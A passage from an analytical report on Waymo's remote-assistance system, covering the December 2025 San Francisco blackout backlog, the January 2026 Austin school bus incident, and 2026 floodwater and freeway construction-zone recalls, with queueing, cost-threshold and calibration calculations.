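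## The San Francisco blackout, December 2025

Waymo avoids the problem of inattentive supervisors by not having anyone watch a robotaxi until it sends a question. A remote agent then looks at the scene and replies. This works as long as enough agents are free. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent questions faster than agents could answer them.

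### What the cars ask and who acts

McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the normal procedure to Senator Markey in February 2026. A car's request goes to an available agent with the right training. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is empty or clean, while others are for a path around an obstacle. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a shared pool to wait for another car's request.

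Meanwhile the ADS keeps driving and usually resolves the question itself. If advice arrives, the ADS can reject or postpone it. In one of McNamara's examples, a car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested route, and moved once the road had cleared.

Waymo's cars ask for help even when they could confidently proceed. This makes sense only while a human agent is free and the car loses little by waiting.

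The car has to avoid collisions by itself, as a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 illustrates. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car near a school and hurried into the road between two vehicles in a queue. A Waymo car was approaching at 17 mph. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately. A remote agent in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The girl reported minor injuries.

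A signal takes 300 milliseconds to reach one of Waymo's American centres and return. A car at 17 mph travels 2.3 metres in that time, and the agent still has to look at the picture. The car therefore had to brake on its own. The NTSB has not yet said when the ADS first detected the girl, so it is too early to judge whether the car braked as soon as it could.

### Milliseconds and seconds

The companies reported very different transmission delays to Markey's office. The last column shows how far a car travels at 40 mph during each delay.

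| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms (median) | 2.7 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | 4.5 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 1.8–2.5 m, 8.9 m at worst |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | 5.4 m, 1.4 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3.6 m |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | 6.0 m at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure given | |

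These delays cover transmission only. If the complete answer takes five seconds, a car at 40 mph travels 89 metres before receiving it.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no research on how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous, and there is no federal standard, so each company sets its own limit. The office also criticizes Waymo for using agents in the Philippines, because the delay there is two-thirds longer than in the United States. McNamara replies that the network route matters much more than distance, since Waymo's American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. The overseas link is slower, but it adds only 200 milliseconds to a round trip, or 4% of a five-second answer.

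The companies argue that delays that would be unsafe in remote driving are tolerable when agents only give advice. Nalevanko writes that even if an agent's picture is out of date, a Zoox robotaxi will not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". This is a good defence when the sensors can detect the conflict, as with the cyclist. It is weaker when the car asks because it has misread the scene, and in Austin in January 2026 a Waymo car acted on a wrong answer from an agent. The argument also does not cover a car that stands in a junction while it waits for an answer.

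### The evening of the blackout

According to Fortune, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car asks a human agent to confirm that it may go.

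In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) said that a car with this kind of request waits until an agent handles it. The letter to Markey does not mention this and describes agents as advisers. At a dark signal, however, agents were in effect giving permission, because a car stayed where it was until it got an answer.

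The next table combines information from Waymo's filing and one that the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) wrote on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First signals go dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
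| About 3 pm | Waymo begins to recall cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Fire crews set out for a fire near Grant Avenue; a Waymo car blocks one of them |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
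| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about automated vehicles |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. As The Voice of San Francisco points out, some cars must have stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) confuses stops with cars when it describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis.

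More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers moved two more. The city counted at least four cars that emergency workers had moved, and believes the true number is higher because those workers had more urgent work than keeping records.

Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers, and has not disclosed how many happened because a car was waiting for an agent. At a city hearing in March 2026, it declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026). So we know the backlog blocked streets, but not how long a typical car waited.

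The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. The city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times, for more than two and a half hours in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. City staff called at 5:28 pm to have the car blocking the ambulance moved, and again at 5:55 pm to ask when Waymo's field team would arrive. A dispatcher calling about the car on Grant Avenue was on hold at 5:45 pm and still waiting at 5:53 pm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned the company's chief executive.

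The hotline had failed before, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Soon after the blackout, some experts told Axios they suspected that a loss of mobile phone service had cut the cars off from their human agents. In its accounts, Waymo attributes the problem to the number of requests and does not mention lost connections. The cause matters because better network coverage would not have shortened a queue for human agents.

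### How the queue grows

Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long each one took, so the figures in the following example are illustrative, except for the roughly 70 agents Waymo reported having on duty in February 2026.

If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can clear 140 requests a minute. Suppose 800 cars are in the area and each sends a request after every four minutes of driving. While all of them are moving, they send 200 requests a minute, so the queue starts to grow by 60 a minute. It cannot do so for ever, because a car that is already waiting sends no new request. If *Q* cars are waiting, then

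growth per minute = (800 − *Q*)/4 − 140.

The queue stops growing when *Q* reaches 240. At that point, the 560 cars still moving send 140 requests a minute, as many as the agents can handle, and each car waits 240/140, or 1.7 minutes. The next table shows where the queue settles under other assumptions.

| Agents | Time per answer | Driving between requests | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
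| 70 | 30 s | 8 min | 47 | 0.5 min |
| 70 | 30 s | 4 min | 240 | 1.7 min |
| 70 | 45 s | 4 min | 427 | 4.6 min |
| 35 | 30 s | 4 min | 520 | 7.4 min |

In the first row, some agents are always free, so the wait is just the time it takes to answer. In the second, the cars ask twice as often and the wait more than triples. In the last, there are half as many agents and the wait is more than four times as long. The last row may be closer to what happened, because Waymo's agents serve its whole fleet and could not all attend to San Francisco.

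The third row accounts for harder questions. Agents take longer to assess a junction full of stationary cars than an empty one, so the backlog can slow them down just when they need to be quick.

Cars can also block each other. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment. If four cars are stuck behind a fifth, answering their requests doesn't help until the fifth moves. An agent who takes requests in order of arrival may therefore spend two minutes on answers that no car can use yet.

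Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed from pictures of the blackout that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than a shortage of agents alone would have. Waymo has since told the city that it created a kind of triage for operational problems, which fits Smith's suggestion but does not confirm it.

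### One threshold for a whole fleet

A rule for asking can work well in each car and still fail when all the cars follow it at once. Waymo plans its staffing from past requests by city and time of day and from the mileage it expects. This is reasonable if the cars become unsure independently of one another. If they then send an average of 100 requests a minute, the number in any one minute will usually be within about 10 or 20 of that average and will almost never exceed 140. A blackout makes hundreds of cars unsure about the same thing at the same time, and the number of requests that will follow cannot be predicted from records of ordinary days.

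The cost formula from the start of this report shows what goes wrong. In its first example, the cost of a mistake was 1,000 and the cost of asking, *A*, was 5, which gave a threshold of 0.985. If a long wait in a junction raises *A* to 50, the threshold should fall to 0.94.

Suppose a car is 96% confident it can cross safely, and crossing without asking has an expected loss of 40. On an ordinary day, asking has a loss of 15, so the car should ask. During the blackout, asking has a loss of 60, so it should cross without asking. A car with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.985 will ask on both days.

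Even a car that adjusted for its own wait would ask too often, because each request also delays the cars behind it in the queue. Drivers who join a traffic jam ignore the delay they cause others in the same way. Only the company can see the whole queue, so it has to adjust the threshold for asking.

But lowering the threshold means more cars will cross on a wrong reading, and a mistake at a chaotic junction may do more harm than usual. If the penalty for a mistake doubles to 2,000 while *A* stays at 50, the threshold rises to 0.965, and the car should ask after all. The 7,000 crossings suggest that Waymo's cars can handle most dark signals, but Waymo doesn't say how many of them an agent had confirmed.

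Pulling over before the junction would be a better fallback and avoid some of this tradeoff, because the car could wait several minutes without blocking an ambulance. Its *A* would stay low even with a long queue, although dense traffic might leave it nowhere to stop.

The company can also reduce the number of cars. Nalevanko writes that Zoox tracks how busy its agents are in real time and, when necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more agents or transfers work to another centre. Making fewer robotaxis available addresses the cause of the queue, provided Zoox acts before the cars are stuck. Waymo can also bring in more agents and reassign work between centres, but that did not prevent the backlog on 20 December.

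### What Waymo changed

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and that they worked during smaller outages. The fleet had since grown too large for the rule. At the March hearing, Waymo's product director said the cars' cautious approach to dark signals, combined with the scale of the blackout, had overloaded the system.

The main change lets Waymo mark a region as having lost power. A car that reaches a dark signal there can be more confident that the signal is off, so it needs less confirmation even though its threshold is not lowered. One update can replace hundreds of separate requests. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can respond sooner.

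Marking a region still leaves some risks. Police officers directed traffic at some junctions during the blackout, and a car that confidently applied the four-way-stop rule there would be wrong. Marking also helps only with power cuts. After an earthquake, cars might request help with damaged roads, debris or crowds, and an alert that counts requests about traffic signals could miss the surge in requests.

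Waymo told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and increased training for the people who answer the hotline, but it did not say how many extra staff it had hired to handle surges. The fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, which would bypass the telephone queue. Waymo's representative would not commit to that at the meeting.

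### Who should have prevented it

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, which supports his view. Waymo's incident manager told the March hearing that the company had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations.

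But suspending the service does not clear the streets. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, when cars still had to find somewhere to park or drive back through dark junctions. An earlier suspension would have helped mainly by giving the cars time to leave before the queue built up.

Smith is more critical of the cars' design. A Level 4 vehicle, the kind Waymo says it operates, should not need a human to reach a safe state. Smith says Level 3 is arguably the more accurate label for a car that pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not. Smith has also pressed SAE International for four years to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, which can currently include stopping in a traffic lane.

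Koopman and Smith may both be right, but Smith's criticism is more fundamental. More agents would have shortened the waits, but the waits would have done far less harm if the cars could have cleared the junction by themselves. Cars with that ability could also still clear a junction if an earthquake cut off the agents.

Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the earlier study of how vehicles queue for an operator, does not consider the event unusual. "California loses power all the time," she told Axios. She says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

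So far, regulators have mostly collected information. At a conference with the state commission on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. The company declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing confidentiality, but released the figures three weeks later.

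The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency then asked the commission to require emergency plans, with stricter requirements for larger fleets and joint exercises to test the plans. It also wants companies to report the location and duration of every long stop, which would show whether stalled cars tend to cluster near hospitals, fire stations or depots. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the rulemaking needed to address. A separate state law, due to take effect by July 2026, requires companies to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

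Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that Waymo's cars worsened a holiday traffic jam in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and that the mayor contacted the state about what it could do.

Six weeks later, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state. Staff had asked the company how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and accepted its description of its response teams and procedures. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout. Staff ruled the objection out of scope, partly because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for the cars' safe operation on the road.

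In September, a commissioner proposed a ruling in the proceeding in which Waymo had been asked about the blackout. The proposed ruling, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles. Its table of contents lists nothing on stalled cars or emergency plans.

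## The Austin school bus, January 2026

In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars waited too long for answers. Three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, one of its cars stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent about it. The agent gave a wrong answer while children were still boarding, and the car drove past the bus.

### What happened on East Oltorf Street

The fullest account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that the board may revise. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. It was flashing its red lights and had two stop arms out on the driver's side. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no median. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these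 signals and to stay stopped.

A Waymo car with nobody in it, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

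The NTSB has not said what the agent could see, how long the agent looked or how confident the ADS was. The first three cars drove between the Waymo car and the bus, so they may have briefly blocked the cameras' view. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so they can look switched off in a still image or at a quick glance. Either could have contributed, but the stop arms should have been visible for longer.

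The wording of the question may have contributed to the mistake. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so an incorrect "No" could come from an error about either one. Two separate questions would take slightly longer to answer, but they would let Waymo tell which mistake an agent had made.

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports that the agency later added another incident to the same investigation, in which a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

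### The recall of December 2025

Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault that caused cars to pass school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the company builds its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

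In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past its stop arm. By mid-November, Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritise staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights over keeping out of the bus's way.

In the recalled software, the ADS moved off based on its own calculation, and Waymo describes no call to an agent. On 12 January, the car stopped, sent a question to an agent, and moved after the agent answered. The November update probably could not have prevented this, because it instructs the car to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, and the agent had just answered that this was not one.

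Other cars also passed buses after the update. In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, and the agency has not yet established why. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

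Nobody has published how many of these incidents involved a remote agent, so the 12 January incident may be unusual. Some may also predate the recalled software. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), and any before the August release must have had another cause.

Waymo and its critics disagree about how its cars compare with human drivers around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believes its November update made the cars better than human drivers. Koopman's rough estimate is that their record was perhaps ten times worse. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, as the scene on East Oltorf Street shows, but five cars at one bus stop are too few to show whether they do so more or less often than Waymo's cars.

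### Can a car reject a wrong answer?

All seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey said their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the advice.

A missing licence is an unlikely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and the Waymo agents without US licences work in the Philippines. A slow connection is an unlikely explanation too. The bus was showing its signals when the car stopped and still had its arms out when the car drove past, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown them.

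The remaining question is why the car followed the advice. In his letter to Markey, McNamara wrote that Waymo's ADS "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe", and that the company checks this with every software release. A car can refuse an unsafe path because its sensors can detect a cyclist or a parked van in the way.

An answer about a fact is harder to check. The car on East Oltorf Street asked about the signals because it couldn't read them reliably with its own sensors, so it had little to check the reply against. The road ahead was probably clear, so a system that checks for obstacles would have classified driving on as safe. McNamara doesn't say whether Waymo's tests include wrong answers to factual questions.

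Waymo told NHTSA that even when its cars wrongly passed school buses, the cars could still detect people and avoid collisions. This gives some protection, but drivers must stop for school buses because a child may step out from behind one, hidden from the car's sensors until then. The car may then brake and still hit the child, as happened in the Santa Monica crash.

The car had some evidence against the agent's answer, since it had stopped for the bus. It could have given that evidence more weight or looked at the bus again before moving. The companies' assurance is therefore reasonable for suggested paths but weak for questions of fact. For such questions, the human error rate *h* in the cost rule should be close to the agents' error rate, because the car will catch few of their mistakes.

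Outsiders can't tell how often such mistakes happen. Markey asked each company to describe any crash, disengagement or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Wempe replied that Motional had had no such crash or near miss, while Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential. Nalevanko of Zoox pointed to the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA, but those would not include an incident like the one in Austin, which involved no crash. That incident was discovered because Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Koopman notes that where buses have no cameras, reports depend on someone seeing the robotaxi pass the bus.

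### What a higher error rate changes

The opening example of the cost rule used a loss of 1,000 for an error and 5 for a call. With those values, a car should ask when its confidence is below 0.985 if agents are wrong 1% of the time, but only when it is below 0.945 if they are wrong 5% of the time. At the 5% rate, a car that is 96% confident should act on its own reading, because its expected loss is 40, compared with 55 for asking.

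But this doesn't help a car that is very unsure. Suppose the car in Austin was 60% confident that the signals were off. Driving on without asking would have had an expected loss of 400, compared with 55 for asking. Asking would still have been better if agents were wrong three times in ten, with an expected loss of 305.

The car could also have waited for the bus to leave. A stop usually lasts a minute or two. If that delay counts as a loss of 20 units, waiting is better than asking or driving on.

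Waiting isn't always possible, because the bus might be parked with its signals off, and then the agent's answer is useful. The cost rule treats this answer as a replacement for the car's own reading, but the car could combine the two. If agents are equally likely to be wrong about active and inactive signals, then after a "No",

odds that the signals are on = odds before the call × *h* / (1 − *h*).

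The table shows the chance that the signals are on after a "No". In the last column, two agents have said "No" and their mistakes are independent.

| Car's own estimate before the call | One agent, wrong 1% of the time | One agent, wrong 5% of the time | Two agents, each wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 32.1% | 2.4% |

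If the penalty is 1,000 for passing an active bus and 20 for a needless wait, the car should drive on only when the chance that the bus is active is below about 2%. If the car initially puts that chance at 50%, it can accept a "No" from an agent who is wrong 1% of the time, but not from one who is wrong 5% of the time. If it starts at 90%, it should stay stopped even after two agents with the 5% error rate have said "No".

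These figures are too optimistic if the same thing, such as glare on the bus's lights, misleads both the car and the agent. The agent's "No" would then add little to the evidence the car already had.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to require stronger evidence for passing a school bus than for waiting for it. But a waiting car holds up everyone behind it. After a mass shooting in Austin a few weeks later, a confused Waymo car blocked an ambulance until a police officer got in and drove it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles to avoid this kind of obstruction, and that feature led to the fault it recalled in December. The car therefore also needs a rule for when to stop waiting. It could move once it detects that the stop arms have folded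 in or the bus has driven off, and call for human help again if neither happens within a minute or two.

Waymo could also have a second agent review each "No." A "Yes" wouldn't need a review, because a wrong "Yes" only keeps the car waiting. If two agents are each wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss an active signal once in 400 cases. But if half of each agent's mistakes come from a bad picture that misleads them both, they will both be wrong about once in 40 cases, only half as often as one agent alone. The second agent should therefore see a different camera view or a later moment. A second review also takes another agent's time, which would matter little on a quiet morning but would have lengthened the queue in the San Francisco blackout.

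Agents could be allowed to answer "unsure". They could then pass on a case instead of guessing, as a machine can under Chow's rule. Suppose agents make 5 mistakes in 100 answers. If they instead say "unsure" in 10 of those cases, including 4 they would have gotten wrong, only 1 of the remaining 90 answers is wrong. The NTSB doesn't say whether the agent in Novi had such an option.

The drawback is that 10 cars still need an answer, and agents may say "unsure" too often or too rarely. McNamara writes that Waymo measures agents on correctness and handling time, and that it immediately suspends the certification of agents who make mistakes until they have retrained. Penalising mistakes encourages agents to say "unsure", while measuring speed may discourage them from taking a second look. Waymo would have to count a justified "unsure" as correct and not penalise the extra time.

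Another remedy is to show agents the evidence that made the car stop. Nalevanko says Zoox's agents can see what the ADS detects and plans to do. For a school bus, the display could include a close-up of the stop arm and a few seconds of video in which the lights flash. This takes longer to review than a single picture. Showing the car's estimate as well could make the agent's answer less independent, because people tend to trust a machine's reading too much. If the display showed "signals probably off", a hurried agent might agree without checking. The agent should see the video first and the car's estimate only after answering.

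Waymo could avoid the question by keeping its cars away from school buses. Austin's school district asked it to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off students, and Waymo refused. Koopman suggests less drastic alternatives, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the buses' online tracking to avoid them. Pausing the service would lose fares at two busy times of day, and safety drivers would be expensive, but either could have started immediately, while Waymo looked for a software fix.

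How much of this is worth doing depends on *h*, which Waymo could measure by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into its agents' ordinary work. Waymo already trains its agents on recorded events. In 400 scenes, agents with a 1% error rate would make about 4 mistakes and agents with a 5% error rate about 20, so the two would be easy to distinguish. At 30 seconds a scene, the test would take a few hours of agents' time. It would have to include enough hard cases, such as a stop arm half hidden by passing traffic.

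## Floodwater and freeway construction zones, 2026

The car in Austin stopped and asked a person, who answered wrongly. In two other kinds of failure that Waymo reported in 2026, the error came earlier. One car detected floodwater but responded too weakly, and others drove into freeway construction zones, in some cases without recognising them.

### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to get through, slowed down and kept going. Waymo says that its cars may slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads, and that driving into it can make a car lose control.

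Slowing down is often a good first response to doubt because it gives the car more time. If a car can brake at 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 40 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 10 metres from 20 mph. But the car has to use that time to stop or to get an answer, and Waymo doesn't say whether this car asked an agent for help. Slowing down also helps less in deep water than when the risk is a collision, because a slow car can still stall or float.

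Suppose the car estimated only a 20% chance that the water was impassable. If driving into impassable water has a loss of 1,000, driving on has an expected loss of 200. Stopping on a 40 mph road is also risky, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. But even if stopping has a loss of 50, it is the better choice whenever the chance of impassable water is above 5%.

Waymo left the cause field in the filing blank. Its software may have heavily penalized stopping on fast roads, which would fit a defect limited to higher-speed roads, but that is a guess. If so, a better water detector would not have helped, because the existing one had already detected the water.

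On the same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, and four days later it decided to recall the software on 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions were an interim remedy. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told Waymo to add a description of the final remedy to its report.

### Construction zones in April and May

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes 13 occasions when its cars entered freeway construction zones. The first six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

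On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that none of the 13 entries led to a collision or injury.

Waymo gives two causes for the May entries but doesn't say how many cars each one affected. Some cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, and others may have given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. A car with the second problem could have identified the cones correctly and with high confidence, and still have driven between them to avoid the other hazard. No trigger based on perception confidence would have stopped it. The recalled school bus software also prioritised wrongly, putting clearing the road ahead of staying stopped.

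The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began updating them on 16 June and finished by 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones and to allow more remote assistance if a car enters one.

The slowing rule is the most useful of these measures for an unsure car, because it applies when the car has detected only a possible hazard. During a five-second wait for an agent's answer, a car covers 145 metres at 65 mph and 56 metres at 25 mph. The added remote assistance is for cars that have already entered a zone, so it can only help them leave. Both measures also depend on the car detecting that something may be wrong.

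Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, according to its filing. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July, perhaps because service returned in stages.

### The autumn entries and California's restriction

The problem continued after the remedy. In November, Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The next table combines the June filing with press accounts of the November one.

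| Date in 2026 | Entries | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving, then improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving, then updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Made an update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Took its driverless cars off freeways |

The 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The wording suggests that Waymo tried to route cars away from closures instead of making them better at recognising them.

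It is not quite certain that this update failed, because reports differ on whether one incident happened before or after it. Three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the incident to 5 November, before the update. The filing, as reported, has three cars entering coned-off lanes on 9 November, after the update. These are probably the same three cars, and the later date is more likely. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places the Burlingame incident in the previous week.

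A day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were running a traffic break, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear the road ahead. Hogan was also confused on first encountering one, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. Slowing down and staying behind is a good default for a self-driving car too, because it doesn't require the car to recognize what the police are doing.

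On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the entries had continued despite the corrective actions taken after May. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle. Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in its other markets. It still tests there with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

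Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November and announced it the next day, with the final remedy still in development. A second recall, filed at the same time, followed a collision in which a car had been obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer. A human driver would remember the officer's signal while the officer was out of view. Waymo says it completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

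Two weeks without an entry, at the same mileage, would look like good evidence of an improvement when the DMV decides whether to lift the restriction. Eight entries in 37 days is one every 4.6 days. If nothing had changed and the entries were independent, there would be only about a 5% chance of going two weeks without one.

But the entries aren't independent. Five happened on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three at a single closure in November, which suggests that when one car misreads a closure, the cars behind it often do the same. So Waymo should count closures instead of cars. If the eight autumn entries came from four closures, it would need about four weeks without an entry to have the same evidence. As a simple safeguard, Waymo could also close a stretch to the rest of the fleet once one car has entered a closed lane there, or even slowed because it suspected one, much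 as it now marks regions that have lost power.

### Why a confidence threshold misses these errors

Waymo did not publish the confidence scores from these incidents, and some may have been low. But if a car was highly confident that a closed lane was open, a confidence threshold would not have caught the error.

High scores for wrong readings are common in unfamiliar scenes because of how a classifier computes them. With two labels, "open" and "closed", a typical network calculates

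confidence in "open" = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*),

where *s* is the evidence for "open" minus the evidence for "closed". If *s* is 2, the confidence is 0.88, and if *s* is 5, it is 0.993. The network learned from its training scenes what counts as evidence. Suppose it learned that clear lane markings and an empty road ahead mean an open lane. A closed lane may have fresh markings and no traffic at all, so *s* is large. If the cones stand in an arrangement that the network has rarely seen, they may add little on the other side. The score tells the car which of the known labels fits better, and it can be very high when the scene is unlike anything in the training data.

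Good calibration on average does not prevent this. For example, a robot might make 10,000 readings, each with a confidence of 0.99, with 9,900 from ordinary roads and 100 from construction zones.

| Scenes | Readings | Errors | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 9,900 | 50 | 99.5% |
| Construction zones | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

This system is perfectly calibrated overall, but in construction zones it is right only half the time. If the company expands to roads where construction zones are ten times as common, the same software will be right only about 94.5% of the time when it reports 0.99. Its calibration is worse because the mix of scenes has changed. A conformal threshold has the same weakness, since its guarantee is also an average over scenes like those before the expansion.

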